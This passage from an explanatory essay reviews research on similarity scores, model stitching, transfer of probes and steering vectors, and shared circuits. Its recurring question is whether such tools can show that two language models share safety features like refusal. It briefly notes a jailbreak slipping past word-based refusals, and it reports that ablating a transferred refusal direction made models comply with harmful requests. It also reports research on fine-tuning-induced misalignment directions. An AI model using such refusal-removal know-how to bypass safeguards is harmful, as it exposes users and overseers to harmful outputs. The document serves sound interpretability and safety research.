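The refusal example works only if an important feature can have a small variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which ordinary training produces such features.

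In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to classify its inputs by two properties. One was easy, because a linear rule could compute it, and the other was hard, because it was highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, and its last layer used a linear classifier for each. But in the layer just before that, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

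This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that no linear map can convert into one another. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" by drawing its internal boundaries in different places. A large network may use several of these forms at once, which spreads the feature's variance over many directions.

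This imbalance made the RSA scores misleading. A network that had learned both properties scored as very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Even networks that had all learned the same hard task did not score as particularly similar to one another.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks, and also find that features common in the training data get more variance. These results mean that we can't infer a feature's importance from its share of the variance, although CKA roughly weights features that way. The results don't show how much variance refusal, deception or any other safety-relevant feature has in a given chatbot.

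### Testing the scores against behavior

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed judging similarity scores by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. Their language experiments used BERT, an early transformer.

One test removed information from BERT's last layer by deleting its principal components, the independent directions along which activations vary, starting with those of least variance. A linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative tracked what was lost. The test measured how much had to be deleted before each similarity score showed a larger distance between the reduced layer and the original than between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

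| Score | Components deleted before the score exceeded the yardstick | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. As the refusal example would suggest, the researchers could delete all but about 23 of the layer's 768 components before CKA measured a larger difference than a change of random seed produces.

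But projection-weighted CCA had the opposite fault. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes had neither problem to the same degree and was the most consistent of the three across the paper's tests.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs are more relevant to safety. Ding and colleagues took 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. All were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers used activations on ordinary sentences to measure each copy's distance from the most accurate one. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy on the difficult sentences was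 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So activations on familiar inputs contained some information about behavior on unfamiliar ones.

That result did not hold in harder settings. When the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on a stress test involving antonyms and to between 0.03 and 0.12 on one involving numbers. For image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.06 or less.

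Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) assessed CKA more favorably in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They tested whether pairs of models with similar activations also made similar decisions, using 19 image models and 20 datasets. The average correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

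Much of the encouraging correlation between the top three scores and behavior may come from how easy it is to tell trained models from untrained ones. The comparison included models with random weights, and the scores that tracked behavior best were also the best at separating these from trained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at coarse differences between models. They also measured behavior by fitting a new linear readout to each model's activations, so their results provide little evidence about models whose own readouts differ, like the toy networks that refused opposite requests.

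Linear predictivity did poorly because it is too flexible. It gave high scores for predicting untrained networks' activations from those of trained networks, even though untrained networks can't do anything useful.

Language models have had less testing of this kind. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* describes small transformers of different sizes and random seeds that learned an artificial language with hierarchical structure. The tests included new combinations of familiar elements. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which representation the researchers compared.

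### When three scores miss the same difference

Even when used together, RSA, CKA and Procrustes can all miss the same thing. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a term to the training objective that pushed each neuron to respond mainly to one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, and the first three rows measure similarity to the networks trained without this term.

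| | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the neurons that matter for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |

Only the differences in the bottom two rows were statistically significant. The specialized networks relied on more separate sets of neurons for different digits and handled blur less well.

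The scores missed the specialization partly because they are designed to ignore rotation, which can turn specialized neurons into unspecialized ones. Missing the gap in accuracy on blurred digits is a more serious omission, because that gap is a difference in behavior. But it is only 3.6 percentage points, in small networks on an easy task, and Bertram and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), not in its main program. The work is good evidence that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that the gaps are large.

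Every similarity score depends on the inputs used to compute it, so the specialized networks' scores might have dropped if the researchers had used blurred digits. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two systems that transform their inputs in fundamentally different ways, one based on the distance between two inputs and the other on the angle between them. In a made-up dataset of birds and bicycles, inputs that were close together also happened to lie in similar directions, so RSA rated the two systems as highly similar. The same two systems scored low on dogs and airplanes, where distance and direction didn't match in this way.

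### Do large models converge?

These failures may matter less as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should come to represent that world in much the same way.

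The argument that larger networks trained on more tasks will develop more similar representations is reasonable. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should narrow the options. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to both find the best solution, if there is one. This fits the theory of linear networks, in which hidden representations can vary only where the training objective doesn't constrain them.

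Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared image models with language models, using about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Their main score was based on mutual nearest neighbors. For each picture, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to the image model and the 10 most similar captions according to the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the image models.

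Later work has mostly confirmed that models share something, but it has cut down what the scores can prove.

### Correcting for chance, width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to how similar their representations are.

A CKA score can be high just because the layers are wide. If two layers each have d activations, all of them independent random noise, some will correlate by chance over a finite number of inputs n, and CKA adds up these chance correlations. The expected score is roughly d / (n + d), which is about 0.8 for two unrelated networks with 4,096 activations each and 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes the effect smaller, but the effect still grows with width. The mutual nearest-neighbor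 score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 at any width.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. That score is likely to be higher by chance for deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 60-layer models have 3,600.

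Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the second model's activations to the wrong inputs, which destroys any real relationship, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the original score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

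If a raw score is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.25. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction, with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbors. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them or on the overall shape of the representation.

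*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbors. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, so agreement on them may only show that both models group cars with cars. In a larger collection, the 10 nearest neighbors are much closer matches. For an image model, they might be cars photographed from the same angle, while for a language model they might be captions that mention the same make of car. As the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they kept the number of neighbors at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

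*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that image and text models agree much more on how clusters of items relate to one another than on how items are arranged within each cluster, and that the first ten principal components capture most of the agreement.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether the trend holds for newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests are no longer more similar to image models, although the trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough. According to both papers, an image model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

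Comparisons between language models matter more for safety than the debate over images and text, because they are the ones developers will usually want to make. The evidence that language models share structure is strong. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs and compared how the models arranged the captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The RSA scores between models were 0.94 to 0.98, and pairs of similar models also kept much of their neighbor overlap in collections of 15 million.

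But these scores are for captions of ordinary photographs. Two models can have similar representations of dogs but refuse different requests, and the refusal pair shows that such a difference may barely affect a score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that scores based on covariance can't establish what a representation is about. If every dog in the test photographs is outdoors, we can't tell from a high score whether the models share a representation of dogs or of the outdoors.

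### What high and low scores justify

A perfect score justifies a strong conclusion, but only about the layer and inputs compared. If the Procrustes distance is 0, some combination of rotation, shift and change of scale turns one model's activations into the other's. A linear probe for one model will then work on the other after the same adjustment. The models can still behave differently because of their later layers.

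A near-perfect similarity score justifies much less than a perfect one. If a probe has weights w, its readings on the two models can differ by at most ‖w‖ × ‖XQ − Y‖ in total, where Q is the rotation that best aligns X with Y. This bound is useful for features with large variance but not for those with small variance. In the refusal pair, with the tables unscaled, it allows the difference between the two models' refusal readings to have a variance of up to 2. The two readings are completely unrelated, and the bound permits this because the refusal feature has a variance of only 1.

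A high similarity score, if it is also well above what shuffled data would give, is evidence that the models share the structure that accounts for most of their activations on the test inputs. It isn't evidence that they share any particular small feature, so researchers have to measure that feature directly, on inputs where it varies.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models produce different outputs, their representations must differ somewhere, unless the final layer explains the difference. Known differences in behavior can therefore be used to check a similarity score. If two models behave differently but have matching final layers and a close to perfect score at every earlier layer, the score must be missing a difference in their representations. A developer could run this check on models already known to differ in their refusals before relying on the score for a new model.

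A low score means the activations differ in a way the score counts, which may or may not affect behavior. For example, the rescaled toy networks had a Procrustes similarity of 0.24, but their outputs never differed. A drop in the score after a model update is a good reason to retest any frozen probe, but it isn't enough to conclude that the new version is less safe.

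## Does it prove similarity if parts of two models work together?

A similarity score compares two networks' activations without running the layers that come after them. In model stitching, researchers pass one network's activations through the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. Success doesn't prove that the two networks represent their inputs in the same way, because the combination can work when they have much less in common.

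### How stitching works

Researchers cut two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, at a chosen layer. They keep the first part of the sender and the last part of the receiver, freeze the weights of both, and put a small new layer, the stitch, between them. The stitch usually computes an affine map

T(h) = Wh + b

where h is the sender's activations. Training adjusts only W and b, usually to make the joined network give the right labels. If the joined network is then about as accurate on test data as the complete receiver, the researchers call the two networks compatible at that layer.

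The rescaled toy network, whose outputs always match the original's, shows why stitching is appealing. A stitch that multiplies the first activation by 10 and the second by 0.1 connects the original to the rescaled network perfectly, whereas CKA counts the rescaling as a difference.

Stitching can't show that the sender and the receiver behave alike, because it always throws away the sender's later layers. For example, the toy networks that refuse opposite requests have identical hidden layers, so a stitch that just copies its input connects them perfectly. The joined network behaves exactly like the receiver because it uses the receiver's readout.

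Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. In 2021, two groups showed that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be stitched with little loss of accuracy (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*). This suggested that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations. One of the groups, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak, argued that networks with very different representations could not be stitched this way.

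### Distant layers that fit together

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of blocks. A sender layer worked well with the receiver layer at the same relative depth and with every earlier one, though the researchers had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbors. Activations from near the end of one network could enter another near its start, go through most of the processing again, and still produce the right label.

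Stitching mostly failed when either network was untrained, so the stitch was not solving the task by itself. Hernandez and colleagues saw two possible explanations for why stitching worked. Late layers might still contain everything the earlier layers need, which could be as little as the class of the image. Or the stitch might produce activations that are quite unlike the receiver's normal ones but still lead to the right answer. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the normal ones, but the results didn't show which explanation was right.

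### Colors that pass for digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they had trained to use different cues. They gave each handwritten digit its own background color, so either the shape or the color was enough to classify an image. One network learned from digits on randomly colored backgrounds, where only shape was useful. Other networks learned to classify the color, from images with either an unrelated digit or no digit.

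The researchers then stitched these networks into the digit network, using images in which shape and color matched. The joined networks were more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer they tried. With the stitch before the first main block, for example, the sender trained on plain color patches raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. On the usual interpretation, this would mean that a network that had never seen a digit during training represented the images in the same way as one that recognized digits by shape.

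One objection is that the color network's early layers might pass on shape information that the network itself never uses. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain color patches. The receiver was an ordinary grayscale digit network that was 99.0% accurate on digits. They assigned one digit to each color, and the joined network labeled 100% of the patches correctly wherever they put the stitch.

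The 100% is less remarkable than it sounds, because an untrained sender also reached 100%, and so did the digit network when it served as its own sender. Ten plain colors are so easy to tell apart that almost any layer will keep them separate. This experiment also departs from normal practice, because the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's. The experiment with matching shapes and colors stayed closer to normal practice, so it challenges the usual interpretation more directly.

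Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random numbers. They picked a random vector for each class, scattered points around it, and trained a stitch to feed these points to the receiver. This clustered noise was fully compatible with the digit network. They then tested larger networks, including one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and one trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which altered textures force a network to rely on shape.

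| What the stitch received | Receiver | Accuracy with the stitch before the first block | Accuracy with the stitch before the final layer | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ten classes of photographs, from an ImageNet network | Birdsong network | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Photographs, from an ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet network | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
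| Stylized pictures, from a Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet network | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Some combinations fail, especially in early layers. But a failure may only mean that training didn't find a good stitch, and Smith and colleagues trained these stitches for just 20 epochs without tuning the settings.

In another experiment, researchers cut a digit-recognition network in two and stitched it back together with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked well in the later layers, even though the network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart.

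### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches succeed largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. The stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver's later layers will give it the desired label.

Suppose a sender has one hidden unit whose activation is 1 for red and −1 for green. The stitch T(h) = (1, h) turns red into (1, 1) and green into (1, −1). The original toy network has these same activations for its inputs a and b, so it outputs 2 for red and 0 for green. The sender contains no information about a or b, so the link between red and a comes entirely from the stitch's training.

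The same trick works with more classes. An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets, as long as the points don't all lie in a flat space of fewer than nine dimensions. Ten random points in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never do. If the activations for each class are tightly clustered around one of these points, the map will send them close to that class's target. Stitches in image networks are usually more constrained, because they apply the same map at every position in the image.

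Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider. One digit network was 98% accurate on its own, while noise with a radius of 0.5 gave 99.7% and noise with a radius of 1 gave 96.0%. So noise could look better or worse than the network's own activations, depending on the radius.

Two chatbots could be stitched together for the same reason. Suppose one refuses requests because of their topic, and the other because they contain certain words. If every harmful request in the test set has both the topic and the words, a stitch can connect the two. But a jailbreak that avoids the words would get past only the second chatbot.

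### Matching the receiver's activations

One possible repair is to stop training the stitch on the task. In direct matching, researchers choose the stitch that brings the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same inputs:

minimize the average of ‖T(h_sender) − h_receiver‖

Using image classifiers, Balogh and Jelasity compared this with ordinary training, which they call task loss matching. In one test they stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network. Under any sensible measure, each layer should be most similar to itself. This was always true with direct matching, but with task loss matching it was true for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and 24% in a small vision transformer.

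Every task-trained stitch started from the direct-matching solution, so training had made things worse. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize a layer's normal activations. In most cases, the detectors perfectly distinguished the task-trained stitch's output from normal activations. This is good evidence for the second explanation proposed by Hernandez and colleagues. By contrast, when direct matching gave a high similarity score, its activations looked normal.

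Direct matching was less reliable at finding corresponding layers in two separately trained networks. Judged by the accuracy of the joined network, it picked the right layer 66% of the time for ResNet-18 but only 12% for the vision transformer. The figures for task loss matching were 35% and 10%.

### Testing what a network ignores

Direct matching can also overstate similarity when two cues always occur together. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a sender on photographs with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. The receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. When they stitched the two using photographs with the pixel, the deep layers appeared highly similar, even under direct matching. If every cat photograph has a pixel in the color assigned to cats, a stitch can produce the receiver's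 typical activations for cats without any information about what cats look like.

Their solution is to start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. If the sender relies on the pixel, the resulting image may contain the right pixel but nothing that resembles a cat, so the receiver will respond to it quite differently than to the photograph. They then train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's responses to these artificial images, and test the joined network on normal ones. The stitch gets almost the same activations for both images, so it can't reproduce the receiver's different responses to them.

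With this method, the pixel network's similarity to the receiver quickly fell to chance. It fell less for networks trained on the same photographs but with a different random seed or training method. The method has to use the receiver's responses as targets. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the correct labels instead, the pixel network still looked similar, because the artificial image keeps the original photograph's label.

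This is the most convincing of the fixes to stitching because it tests directly for the kind of difference that ordinary stitching misses. But the experiments cover only image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check the method against.

### Both directions, and the ideal readout

Stitching in one direction can also succeed because the sender has more information than the receiver. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that if the receiver's readout is the best possible one for its representation, and the stitch can be any function, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's representation contains all the information about the task that the receiver's does. To show that the two representations contain the same information about the task, researchers need a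 stitch in each direction.

In the paper's comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the two directions often gave different results. The paper recommends reporting the lower of the two scores.

Testing both directions still wouldn't have shown that the color network uses a different cue. With the stitch before the first main block, the digit network also worked as a sender to the network trained on color patches. The joined network was 98.5% accurate, while the color network alone scored 68.6% on the same images. When shape and color always match, they carry the same information about the label. The two networks are therefore alike for that task under the paper's definition, but that doesn't mean they use the same cue.

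*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses a stricter test. It looks for the part of each network's activations that affects its behavior, swaps that part between networks in both directions, and checks whether the behavior changes as predicted. For example, if one network has counted three objects and another has counted five, transferring the second network's count to the first should make the first respond as if it had counted five. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. Ordinary stitching can miss such differences, partly because it may use activity that has no effect on the behavior of the network it comes from.

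*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but the proof also depends on ideal readouts. It therefore doesn't conflict with Braun and colleagues' result, which concerns the readouts networks actually have. If two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, then for any label that depends only on the input, an ideal readout can predict the label equally well from either representation. A safety team could use the proof to argue that a new, ideal probe would work equally well on either model, but not that the two models will refuse the same requests.

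### Joining language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained the stitches to match activations, so the criticism of task-trained stitches applies less here. The table shows the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Joined model |
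|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

The joined GPT-2 model was about as good as the smaller of the two originals. Both joined Gemma models were worse than either original. In the worse of the two joined models, the typical probability of the correct next token was about 40% of what it was for Gemma-2-9B alone. The original models clearly share a lot of structure, since random activations would predict text very poorly, but they are far from interchangeable.

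Chen and colleagues also used their stitches to transfer probes and steering vectors. When they transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, the probes worked about as well as those trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred well between the two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others.

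### Carrying probes and steering directions between families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested transfer between models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted a linear map between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, mostly Wikipedia sentences and halves of those sentences. They fitted the maps without the labeled examples of true and false answers or of positive and negative reviews, so the maps, unlike a stitch trained on the task, couldn't learn to pair one model's "true" with the other's.

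Probes and steering directions need different maps. Suppose M maps the first model's activations to the second's, and N maps them back. Steering adds a direction d to the activations, so its counterpart in the second model is Md. To apply a probe with weights w to an activation h from the second model, we first map h back with N. The score is w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, so the transferred probe has weights Nᵀw.

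Sadeghi and Becker measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random true answer above a random false one, or a random positive review above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and the models' own probes scored 96% to 98%. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of that advantage over guessing. For example, a probe that started at 97% and kept 85% of its advantage would score about 90%. Transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a smaller share than the probes did.

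This is better evidence of shared representations than a successful stitch trained on the task, at least for truthfulness and sentiment. The gap between probes and steering is less certain. The probes' scores are close to the maximum, which makes their losses look smaller, and the maps fitted the test texts less well than neutral texts. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

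Even within one model, a direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it. At the same level of side effects, steering with the best truthfulness probes had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the models' answers as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. So if a probe works on a new model, that doesn't show that its direction controls the model's behavior.

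Steering experiments need a control to test whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own "misalignment direction" reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115, while random directions did almost nothing in three of the models. Directions from other models reduced the number by 13 to 46 in half of the 12 pairings. But random or unrelated directions worked about as well in those pairings, so the reductions are not evidence that the models share a misalignment direction.

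Refusal may transfer more specifically. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes experiments with a map that can only rotate activations, so it can't create a refusal direction that wasn't already there. Removing the transferred direction made the target models comply with more harmful requests, while removing a random direction sent through the same map had much less effect. The results may differ from Syed's partly because Syed fitted much more flexible maps, with millions of adjustable numbers, to just 115 prompts.

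## Do models that do the same task use the same mechanism?

A successful stitch shows that one network can use another's activations, but not how either network computes its answer. To learn how, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that performs a specific computation. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately.

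*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) describes the universality hypothesis as the claim that models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits. If the hypothesis is right, a safety team that finds the mechanism behind one model's refusals could look for the same mechanism in the next model; otherwise, the team has to start again each time.

### How researchers find a circuit

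The basic tools are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and measure how much the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input but replace a component's activation with the one it had on a different input.

The toy network shows why the choice between ablation and patching matters. Its hidden activations are (1, 1) on input a and (1, −1) on input b, and its outputs are 2 and 0. On input a, setting either activation to zero lowers the output to 1, so ablation makes the two hidden units look equally important. But patching in b's first activation leaves the output at 2, while patching in b's second activation lowers it to 0, so the second unit accounts for the entire difference between the two outputs.

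Patching can also distinguish networks that similarity scores can't. The toy network with readout weights [1, −1] has identical hidden activations, but the same patch to its second unit raises the output from 0 to 2.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whole circuits. One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary were cooking, and John handed a spoon to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted sentence with the opposite answer. They ran the model on the original sentence but gave every connection outside the proposed circuit its activation from the corrupted sentence. If "Mary" still has the higher logit, the circuit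 is faithful, meaning it can produce the behavior on its own. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network cause an output and how they interact. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that describing the features in an activation vector leaves out these interactions.

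### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59 and concluded that the models had learned two different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° from the next, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

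The Clock algorithm adds the angles: 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. But the network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, not as an angle, so it has to use a trigonometric identity:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° ≈ 0.87 = cos 30°

This requires multiplying a number that comes from one input by a number that comes from the other. Attention makes that possible.

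The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions, which requires only addition and halving.

| Sum | Positions | Direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | none | 0 |

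The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line through the center, and doubling either gives 30°, the position of 1. Each answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices. The network can find the right slice using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The algorithm's weakness, shown in the last two rows, is that when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the center, so the network can't distinguish 8 from 10.

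If θa, θb and θc are the angles for the inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give c these logits:

Clock: cos(θa + θb − θc)

Pizza: |cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc)

For the correct answer, the Clock logit is always 1, but the Pizza logit equals the midpoint's distance from the center, so it depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the logits of correct answers varied among pairs with the same difference between a and b, relative to how much they varied overall. This ratio should be low for Pizza and high for Clock. It was 0.17 for a transformer with fixed, uniform attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The researchers also checked whether small changes to either input affected the logits in the same way, as they should if the network just averages the two inputs. The cosine similarity between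 the effects was 0.99 for the first model and 0.33 for the second.

### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers argue that these networks have much more in common. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) groups the neurons that use the same circle and studies each group as a whole. Its analysis includes the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and both plots showed the same disc of midpoints.

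A short calculation explains the disc. In these networks, the input to a neuron is close to cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are angles fixed by training. When the two angles are equal, the sum becomes

(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so every neuron in the group receives some weighted combination of the same two numbers. Across hundreds of trained networks, the angles almost always matched or came close, whether attention was uniform or ordinary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm as originally described is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

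*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks share more abstractly. The Chinese remainder theorem says that several remainders can together determine a number. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows down the answer, but only approximately. On the 12-hour circle, the correct answer gets a Clock logit of 1 and its neighbors get 0.87, which is close enough to risk an error. On a second circle with steps of 150°, those neighbors get −0.87. Adding the logits from both circles gives the correct answer 2 and its neighbors 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

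McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network, which is the same algorithm even when programmers implement it with different data structures. The comparison seems right, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The two models have similar first-layer geometry and follow the same general strategy, yet their logits depend on the difference between the inputs to very different degrees.

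Whether two models use the same mechanism depends on the level of description. All networks that add correctly use the same mechanism at the most abstract level, but almost no two are the same at the level of individual weights. Two chatbots might both refuse by first detecting harm, which is a fairly abstract similarity, but a frozen probe would work on both only if they matched in much more detail.

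### The same steps in different heads

The most studied case in language models is indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

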